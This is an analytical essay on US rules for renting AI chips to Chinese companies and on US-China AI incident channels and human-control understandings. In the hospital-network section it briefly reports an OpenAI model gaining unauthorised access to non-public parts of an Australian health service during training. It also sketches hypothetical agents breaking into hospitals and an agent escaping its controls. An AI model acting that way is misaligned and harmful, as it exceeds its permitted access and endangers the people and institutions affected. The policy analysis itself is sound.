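An exporter who sees a red flag is expected to ask more questions before shipping, but the sale isn't forbidden. The statement was also about training, so renting out chips to run finished models seemed even safer. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to companies based in China, even when they received the chips in a third country. According to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), the guidance settled who could receive a chip but didn't address rentals.

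### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered with a rule that was published and took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. Because it is an interim final rule, BIS is taking comments while it is already in effect, until 19 January 2027.

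Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or another embargoed country remote access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The operative clause sets the threshold at more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the TPP of all the chips added together. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and BIS will review applications case by case.

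Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the threshold, because it also applies across "linked data centers", and the links can be purely digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole".

"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't simply avoid finding out. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS expects the exporter to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The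 rule also covers non-Chinese customers who train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand first serves Thai banks and later rents most of its chips to a company in Shenzhen, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer", which requires a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

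A separate part of the rule deals with smuggling. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their purpose, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. For other applications, BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026).

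### What 12 million TPP can do

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold, so a data centre can rent 757 to Chinese companies without a licence under the new clause. Only 334 of the newer B200s would exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold, although the new threshold counts computing power in use instead of chips shipped.

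To convert the threshold into FLOP, divide by 16, because AI developers do much of their training with 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17

At 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), this comes to

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.776 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training with 8-bit numbers instead would double this to about 4.7 × 10^24.

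Training DeepSeek's V3, which surprised American companies when it came out in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could repeat that run in about four months at a single site just below the threshold. If better methods have halved the computation needed each year since V3's release, matching it would now take about a month. But V3 is two years old, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP at such a site would take more than ten years.

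The threshold applies separately to each site that isn't linked to the others, so a Chinese company could also rent at many small sites:

| Unlinked sites | H100s | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 757 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 3,785 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 7,570 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^25 |
| 50 | 37,850 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |

Fifty sites could together do enough computation in 90 days for a 10^26 FLOP training run. But they couldn't carry out that run in the usual way without being linked, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A company could use unlinked sites to answer customers' questions, test ideas on small models or generate text for training a larger model in China. AI companies already use much of their computing power for such work.

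Each site would be easy to overlook. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 757 H100s draw about 1 megawatt, and Malaysia has been adding thousands of megawatts. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

### What the rule leaves open

The number replaces one vague term, "significant", in most of the places where it matters, but not in the duty on existing data centres to get a licence within 90 days. That duty applies to those supplying a "significant volume", and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define the term there, though 12 million TPP is the natural guess. WilmerHale adds that the rule also doesn't define "remote access" or identify exactly which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift.

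The word "linked" may cause more trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) describes networks that Google, Cisco and Marvell are building so that data centres in different buildings or regions can work as one, because a single site often can't get enough power. Those sites are clearly linked. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models on separate clusters that exchanged updates only once every few hundred steps. Somebody could lengthen the interval further, or send the updates as ordinary files. It isn't obvious when two sites stop being "a unified whole". Morrison Foerster already suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A company might do that to comply or to stay below the threshold, and the result would look the same.

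The threshold also leaves the duration of access undefined. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for one week exceeds the threshold but does only about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, while a company that rents 757 for a year stays below it and does about forty times as much.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" depends on how the chips are used. Online shops and social media companies can use any amount of computing power to rank and suggest products or posts, as long as they use it for nothing else and the exporter files a report. This would be valuable to ByteDance, whose business relies on such systems. But chips that rank videos can also be used to train language models. As with a limit on training runs, an outsider can't easily tell which use is taking place.

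The threshold only determines who has to apply for a licence, and BIS can approve any amount of renting, as it could with H200 sales. Applications to rent the most advanced chips to a Chinese company under the new clause don't face the presumption of denial that applies when the company wants to buy them. If BIS approves most applications, the rule's main effect will be to let the US government know who is renting.

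### "Has never been limited"

In the preamble to the November rule, BIS also says that "for an entity" in the 2023 wording covers exports on behalf of a Chinese company, including when the company bought the chips indirectly or was the main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its total computing power. BIS writes that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to deliveries to such companies. It advises anyone who broke the requirement to report themselves.

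The older control therefore applies alongside the new one, and the two don't cover the same data centres. Suppose one Chinese company rents H100s at each of these sites:

| H100s at the site | H100s the company rents | Licence needed under the new clause? | Covered by the 2023 wording, as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | No | Yes |
| 1,400 | 600 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
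| 5,000 | 4,000 | Yes | Yes |

On this reading, a small site that rents mainly to one Chinese company may still be restricted even if it is below 12 million TPP. An operator could avoid the 50 per cent test by finding more non-Chinese customers, or perhaps by dividing the chips among several unrelated Chinese companies so that none is the main user.

BIS can reasonably argue that its reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words. If a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips because a company in Beijing has agreed to rent all of them for five years, most people would say it bought them for the Beijing company. The rule's purpose also supports BIS's reading, because renting the chips gives the Chinese company nearly everything that owning them would.

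The lawyers' objections are mostly about what BIS did before November. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past data centres "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a "gap" that the new rule closes. The Legal 500 article says without qualification that the earlier controls did not bar remote access. National Law Review suggests that BIS is presenting a new rule as a long-standing one.

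WilmerHale doubts whether the existing statute supports every part of the November rule, both because some of it regulates a service that foreign companies provide abroad and because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it control access to chips through cloud services. BIS apparently supported the bill because it thought it needed the power. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it has not become law.

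BIS has also addressed remote access explicitly when it wanted to, as in its H200 terms of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, which require buyers to prevent "unauthorized remote access". And the words "for an entity" don't suggest a 50 per cent threshold. BIS may be right that the phrase always covered a data centre built entirely for one Chinese company. But a data centre that rented 55 per cent of its chips to one was a borderline case in 2023, and BIS has set a new threshold for such cases while claiming to restate an old one.

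Some of the objections are stronger than others. BIS describes the new clause in the same rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", which seems to concede that the old controls didn't reach that far. But the new clause covers data centres where Chinese companies are minority customers, so both statements could be true.

### Who gets to decide

BIS decides first, and a company has few ways to challenge its decision. The export-control statute exempts the agency from most of the ordinary judicial review of American regulations, so a court may consider the 2023 wording only if BIS tries to punish a company. That company would have a decent defence, because the US Supreme Court held in 2019 that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if the reading would unfairly surprise the people who must obey it. A criminal conviction also requires a wilful violation,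 which would be hard to prove against a company that had followed BIS's published advice.

Few companies will want to test this. Nvidia and the cloud companies need new licences from BIS every year, and a data centre in Johor needs its next shipment of chips. A company that reports itself accepts BIS's interpretation, and one that stays silent risks a heavier penalty if BIS later brings a case. So the undefined phrase now gives Washington leverage over the companies that relied on it, even if a court would eventually side with them. Beijing can't appeal to anyone, since it has no agreement with Washington about what the rule means.

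This resembles Reagan's broad reading of the ABM Treaty, except that BIS is tightening a limit on others, while Reagan was loosening one on his own government. Congress stopped Reagan but has mostly criticized BIS for taking too long.

### Who gained, and where the gap went

Between 2023 and 2026 Chinese AI companies rented chips that they couldn't legally buy, data centres in South-East Asia gained customers, and Nvidia sold chips that it couldn't have sold in China. Washington also gained, though less obviously, because rented chips stay outside China. It can cut off access to them with a rule, as it is now doing, whereas it can't retrieve a chip from Shenzhen. But a Chinese developer keeps any model it has already trained on rented chips, so Washington can take away only future access.

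The gap probably also lasted so long because parts of the American government were content with it. BIS had identified the problem by October 2023, but the Commerce Department under Lutnick was still reluctant to act in 2026. To companies, this silence looked like permission. The Singaporean and Malaysian firms that now face licence requirements could reasonably complain that Washington watched them build for three years.

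The new number should make it much harder for a Chinese company to rent 20,000 chips at one foreign site and train a leading model there. No plausible reading of "linked" or "significant" would exempt such an arrangement, and the exporter would have to ask who the customers were. Whether smaller arrangements are allowed will depend on how BIS reads "linked", "control" and "exclusively used", and lawyers already advise on these terms instead of "for an entity". The M-11 dispute shifted in a similar way after 1994, when the argument moved from range to parts and blueprints, but complete missiles stopped arriving.

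Closing one route also makes the others more attractive. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from China. Singh reports the claim without saying whether the companies rented the chips or smuggled them in. If they were renting, they may now pay more for smuggled chips, which is presumably why BIS added the licences for the five countries.

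Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States. National Law Review points out that the November rule does not by its terms cover a chip in a Virginia data centre, because the chip has never been exported. American officials can monitor a data centre and question its operators more easily in the United States than in Johor. But unless Congress passes something like the Remote Access Security Act, a Chinese company that now needs a licence to rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia may still be able to rent them from an American company in the United States.

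## Do undefined understandings between rivals change what they do?

The understandings between the United States and China on AI have no legal force, most are a sentence or two long, and each government interprets them for itself. Those from 2026 are too new to have much of a track record, but an earlier promise on hacking has one.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying, so China's theft of the personnel records of more than 21 million Americans, discovered that year, would not have broken it.

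Both undefined terms concern what a government knew or intended. If a contractor in Guangzhou stole the design of a jet engine, Beijing could say that it hadn't known, or that the air force had wanted the design. But stealing a steelmaker's price list to give to its Chinese competitor was clearly prohibited.

In June 2016 the security company FireEye published a count of break-ins by 72 groups that it thought were based in China or served the Chinese state. It had found these groups in 262 networks since early 2013, including 182 in the United States. The groups were active in about 60 networks in February 2013 and in fewer than 10 in May 2016.

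But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. If the number stayed at 60 until then and fell by the same percentage every month to 10 in May 2016, it would have been about 19 when Obama and Xi met, so four-fifths of the fall would have come before the agreement. FireEye pointed to several other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the army, American companies' public exposure of its hackers, and the United States' indictment of five of its officers in 2014. In the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials also let it be known that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking.

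FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so its count would also fall if hackers got better at hiding. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the agreement.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the 2015 agreement. A month later the United States indicted two hackers whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. It accused them of a campaign against more than 45 American technology companies, and officials said this broke the agreement. China denied the accusations.

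So the promise may have reinforced, for perhaps two years, a retreat from hacking that Beijing had already begun under pressure. The word "knowingly" gave Beijing an excuse, but it hardly needed one because its officials denied the hacking altogether. The threat of sanctions probably influenced Beijing more than the wording did.

### Nuclear decisions, November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024. According to the White House statement quoted in *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, an article in the Slovak newspaper Pravda, both affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. The official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

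This line is conspicuous in Schelling's sense, but it covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still warn a president of incoming missiles and recommend a response, and the president might have six minutes to agree. American policy was already stricter. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for everything critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out.

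Neither government is known to have changed any plan or weapon because of the 2024 statement. The statement might still matter later, since a government that wanted to automate the decision would have to explain why it was departing from what it had said.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but apparently did not arrange a second meeting. Two years later, after Trump's visit to Beijing, China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

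### Two texts from one summit

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China published separate texts instead of a joint one. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) about seven hours later. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House's wording.

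| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Both leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | "AI" throughout, and nothing about a new name |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
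| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The oddest difference is in what the two sides call the technology. Trump had posted only that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, "super intelligence", according to NDTV Profit's *'Everyone Agreed'*. The Greek news site Reporter, in *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*, reported that Xi had not commented publicly and that his interpreters kept using the Chinese for "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* noted that the administration had not yet defined its new term. Researchers use "superintelligence" for machines far cleverer than people, and very few incidents would count as "SI incidents" under that definition.

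Nobody seems to read it that way, and the difference will probably do no harm. But the White House also wrote that the term describes "the applicable emerging technologies" and didn't list them, so a government that didn't want to report an accident with a simple hacking tool could say the tool was never SI.

The two texts are otherwise close. They differ more on Iran. According to the American text, the leaders agreed that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", while according to the Chinese text they agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. On AI, the main problem is that both texts leave out the same things.

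### What the incident channel leaves open

- The trigger. Five days before the texts appeared, Bessent had proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That threshold was vague, but the published texts contain none at all. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Xi wanted the two countries to guard against "misuse or malicious use" of AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported, which suggests crimes and attacks as much as accidents.
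- The content of a message. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. Bessent called for more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Trump said that week that he was "not looking to open it up", because the United States was ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).
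- The staff. Neither government had said who would run the channel when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) appeared two days before the Shenzhen meeting. A diplomat could pass on a message at once but might not understand it, while an engineer would understand it but couldn't speak for the government.
- The duty to reply. Neither text requires an answer, or sets a time for one. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned that the two countries had no common understanding of how to respond to an alert, so that one of them might mistake an accident for an attack.

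American and Chinese security experts had proposed a fuller package a week before the summit. They feared that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Their proposals would put nuclear systems off limits, require human control over consequential cyberattacks, and set up a hotline (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). The governments took up only the hotline in September.

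### Three formulas from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, the same week Washington issued its new rules on renting AI chips. The next day, Bessent described their agreement in two ways within one sentence, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be ..." (The Straits Times).

Suppose a warship's AI shoots down an incoming missile without asking anyone. "Any military decisions" would require a human to be involved, whereas "major military actions" probably wouldn't. If Bessent meant "any" strictly, he didn't need to add the phrase about major actions. Supporters of the broad reading of the ABM Treaty made much the same argument about Agreed Statement D. Alternatively, "involved" may be so weak that the officer who switched the system on that morning counts.

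American practice supports a loose reading. A Pentagon directive reissued in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but permits some weapons to choose and attack targets on their own. A strict rule about "any" decision would force the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and Bessent announced no such change.

A third formula comes from the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's proposal and doesn't say that Trump accepted it. The formula isn't specifically about armies. A company's AI agent that escaped its controls would breach it but neither of Bessent's formulas.

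Xi's remark can also be read two ways in translation. Global Times reports Xi warning of "safety risks", while Rediff (2026) quotes the same remark as being about "security risks". Chinese usually uses one word, *anquan*, for both. An American official might think a Chinese official was worried about faulty software when the concern was foreign hackers, or the other way round.

The meeting doesn't seem to have filled any of the gaps in the incident channel. Beforehand, the Los Angeles Times reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would discuss the channel, safety protocols and standards for testing advanced models. Afterwards, according to Mint, Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. Xinhua said they had agreed to write an action plan for the whole relationship (Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026)). But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to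 keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government explained how the understanding on military AI would work or who would monitor it.

This is roughly what Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, would have predicted. He said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up (VOA). Kyle Chan of Brookings thought an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave the president more freedom to talk. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, expected no breakthrough in November but thought later agreements could build on a modest one.

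McGuire may be right about treaties, but naming an office and a telephone number requires much less cooperation than slowing down AI development. If the governments can't agree even on a contact point, the race for AI is probably not the only problem.

### An agent in a hospital network

During an internal training exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Something similar could easily happen between the United States and China, for example if an American company's agent broke into a hospital's network in Chengdu.

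The experts VOA consulted expected different thresholds for reporting. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent's September proposal would set a third threshold.

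| What the agent does | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | National security event (Bessent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads appointment lists and leaves | Report | Don't report | Probably don't report |
| Slows the network, so doctors postpone operations | Report | Borderline | Unclear |
| Shuts down the hospital, and patients die | Report | Report | Probably report |

The present wording doesn't require Washington to report any of these. The two governments have agreed to establish a channel, but haven't said that either must use it. Beijing doesn't have to tell Washington about the damage or ask what happened, either.

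Washington might not even know what had happened. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents at home. If the company took four days to notice what its agent had done, the hospital would almost certainly find out first, and Beijing would have to guess who was responsible.

The same applies if a Chinese company's agent breaks into a hospital in Ohio. Bessent wanted each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. But many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack the hospital, Beijing might know nothing about it.

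Even a government that knew everything would have to decide whether to report an incident. Suppose reporting would do it 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, while being found out after staying silent would do 10. It should report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. Without an agreed trigger, it can say that reading a few appointment lists wasn't an "incident". If that excuse reduces the harm from being found out to 4 units, it should report only if it thinks the chance is above 50 per cent.

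A missing threshold can also do harm when both governments are honest and the channel works well. Suppose one in five break-ins by AI agents is a deliberate attack, and attackers never report themselves. If the governments report only 10 per cent of accidents, then out of 100 break-ins, 92 go unreported, and 20 of those are attacks. The probability that an unreported break-in is an attack is

20 / (20 + 72) = 22 per cent

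If they report 90 per cent of accidents, it is

20 / (20 + 8) = 71 per cent

A working channel therefore makes silence much more alarming. If Washington doesn't report a harmless accident because it doesn't meet Chan's threshold, but Beijing expects to hear about every unauthorised access, Beijing could reasonably mistake the accident for an attack.

Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The distinction is sensible, but the affected government often can't make it. It sees only that somebody has broken into the hospital, so it needs the message to know whether the break-in was deliberate.

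### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". They also agreed to do this if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or somebody seemed to be interfering with those systems, when either could create the same risk.

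That trigger is vague too, because each government judged for itself what could create a risk of war. But the agreement was specific about much else. The government whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to render it harmless. The two governments would send urgent messages over the existing hotline, and either could ask the other for information about an unexplained incident. Each also had to announce in advance any missile test that would go beyond its own territory towards the other country. The agreement has no end date, and both governments promised to consult about carrying it out.

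There is little public record of how the agreement was used, and two cases support different conclusions. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into the American warning system, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Moscow apparently learned about the false alarm from the press, and Leonid Brezhnev complained to Jimmy Carter in a private message. American officers had realised within minutes that the attack wasn't real, so Washington could argue that there had been no risk of war to report, but to Moscow it looked like the kind of error the agreement was about.

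In October 1986 a missile exploded in its tube on the Soviet submarine K-219 near Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan about it within about a day and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. By his own account, the incident probably fell below the 1971 threshold, but he reported it anyway. He had good reasons to be open that had little to do with the threshold's wording. The rest of the world had severely criticised Moscow six months earlier for hiding the Chernobyl disaster, and he was due to meet Reagan in Iceland the following week.

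The precise duty to announce missile tests has a better record. Washington and Moscow extended it in 1988, and Russia said it would keep sending notices even after it suspended New START in 2023. The notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that the governments agreed to set up in 1987 and that are staffed day and night. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that people often propose these centres as a model for the AI channel, though they had limitations.

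Routine messaging is perhaps the most useful feature to copy. The two centres exchanged thousands of routine notices a year under the arms treaties, so the staff knew that the equipment worked and that someone would read a message at any hour. Staff on an AI channel reserved for emergencies would have no such practice, and the first message they handled might be the most important. Washington and Beijing could exchange a test message every day, or send each other short accounts of incidents both already know about.

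### Unanswered calls

The United States and China have had a discouraging experience with the telephone lines that have linked their leaders since 1998 and their defence ministries since 2008.

In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter off Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and had to land on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would talk to them. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Biden's Asia policy, complained that calls on the hotlines between the two countries rang for hours in empty rooms. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled several regular military talks and reportedly didn't respond when the Pentagon tried to call. In February 2023 an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart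 the same day. China refused, and later said the United States hadn't created the right atmosphere.

Beijing has had reasons for not answering. Chinese officers may not have authority to talk to Americans before the leadership has settled its position. Beijing also regards many American patrols near its coast as provocations and doesn't want to help make them safer. It may see an AI channel the same way if it thinks the main danger comes from American companies racing ahead.

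The calls in these cases failed because nobody was obliged to answer them, and perhaps because nobody on duty was allowed to. A better definition of "incident" would have made no difference in any of them, since everyone knew that a fatal collision was an incident. The experts have concentrated on the threshold for reporting, but this record suggests that who answers the call matters more. Sisson's advice that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders would depend on someone being obliged and allowed to answer.

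Scheduled meetings have done better, at least when relations are good. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to review how their ships and aircraft had followed the agreed rules for encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). China had called off these talks, among others, in 2022. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

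Triolo thought an AI incident channel could remain useful when tension rises, if it protected sensitive information. AI might be easier to discuss than patrols near Taiwan, because neither government wants its own companies' agents to start a war. But if an agent broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing would be as unwilling to talk as it was after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, and it would have far less time to calm down.

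### What to look for in 2027

If one government used the channel to report an AI accident that the other hadn't noticed, that would be good evidence that the channel matters. Neither government seems to have done this before, and doing so would have drawbacks. Public statements by companies would be much weaker evidence, since OpenAI disclosed its agents' attacks in 2026 without help from the channel.

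It would also be significant if Chinese officials kept replying to messages about AI in the weeks after a dispute, since the military hotlines have not done as well. A dispute could arise when the suspensions of the affiliates rule and of China's rare-earth controls end on 10 January 2027, or if Washington announces more arms for Taiwan.

Some of the preparation should be visible even if the messages are secret. Each government would need to name an office and require its AI companies to report break-ins to it quickly. The promise about military AI is harder to check from outside, but the Pentagon or the Chinese army could publish a rule on which actions need a human's approval. Cancelling a weapon that acts without that approval would be stronger evidence, because the government would be giving something up. More meetings, or another statement that humans should stay in control, would show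 only that the two governments are still talking.

A quiet year would also prove little. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that 2027 brings an accident serious enough to report, and that a working channel would certainly carry a message about it. An observer who gives the channel even odds of working now, and then sees no message all year without knowing whether there was an accident, should lower those odds only to

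(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41 per cent

If an accident became public and it turned out that neither government had sent a message, the same observer should conclude that the channel doesn't work.

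## How a partly defined limit on AI exports or compute could be written

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to train no AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP. That limit would leave many questions open, for example what happens when a model's estimated compute is slightly above it, who can change it, and when the agreement ends. Negotiators have several ways to handle these questions, most of which have been used in arms control or domestic regulation.

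### Rules and standards

"No faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, while "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that the two differ in timing, because legislators decide what a rule requires before anybody acts and a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards.

Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply, because under a standard each person, and later the judge, has to work out what it requires. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 30 cases. Companies ship AI chips abroad all the time, which justifies a precise rule. An AI accident serious enough to alarm both governments may happen only once in several years, so a looser description may be enough. Kaplow also expected people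 to follow rules more closely when it costs them little to find out what the rules require.

A rule can be simple or detailed. "No more than 10^25 FLOP" fits on one line, while the licensing terms for the H200 fill several pages. The one-line rule might block a harmless scientific model and miss a small one trained for hacking. Drafters can reduce such errors by adding detail to the rule.

Kaplow was writing about legal systems with judges. Between rival governments, whichever side acts first tends to decide what a standard means, as Moscow did with "heavy" when it built the SS-19. So an AI agreement that uses a standard needs a procedure for applying it.

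### A fixed core with a grey band

A grey band is a range around a limit in which conduct leads to consultation instead of a finding of violation. A limit on training needs one because outsiders can't measure training runs very well.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, part of a European Commission *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of training text. DeepSeek published both for its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each parameter takes about six operations per token, so the total is

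6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The second method estimates the computation from the hardware used. V3's main training run took about 2.66 million chip-hours. A foreign government that knew this, but could only guess that the chips ran at between 25 and 50 per cent of their top speed, would estimate the total at between 2.4 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^24 operations.

Developers can estimate compute more accurately from their own records. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires their estimates to be accurate to within 30 per cent, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

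Now suppose each government's estimates of the other's runs are within a factor of two of the truth 95 per cent of the time, and are as likely to be double the truth as half of it. If the errors are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is

ln 2 / 1.96 = 0.354

The two governments start consultations when an estimate exceeds 1.5 × 10^25, and declare a violation when one exceeds 2 × 10^25. For a run of exactly 10^25, the consultation line is ln 1.5 / 0.354 = 1.15 standard deviations above the truth, and an estimate will exceed it about 13 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures:

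| True size of the run (FLOP) | Chance that the estimate exceeds 1.5 × 10^25 (query) | Chance that it exceeds 2 × 10^25 (accusation) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 10^25 | 13% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 50% | 21% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 79% | 50% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 97% | 87% |

A government that treated every estimate above 10^25 as a violation would wrongly accuse its rival after half of all runs at the cap. With the band, it would do so after one in forty and would still detect most runs of three times the permitted size.

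The trade-off is that the band misses most smaller violations. A developer that deliberately trains with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP has a 79 per cent chance of avoiding an accusation, so the limit in practice is probably closer to 1.5 × 10^25 than to 10^25. If training methods improve threefold a year, the extra compute is equivalent to about four months of improvement in those methods.

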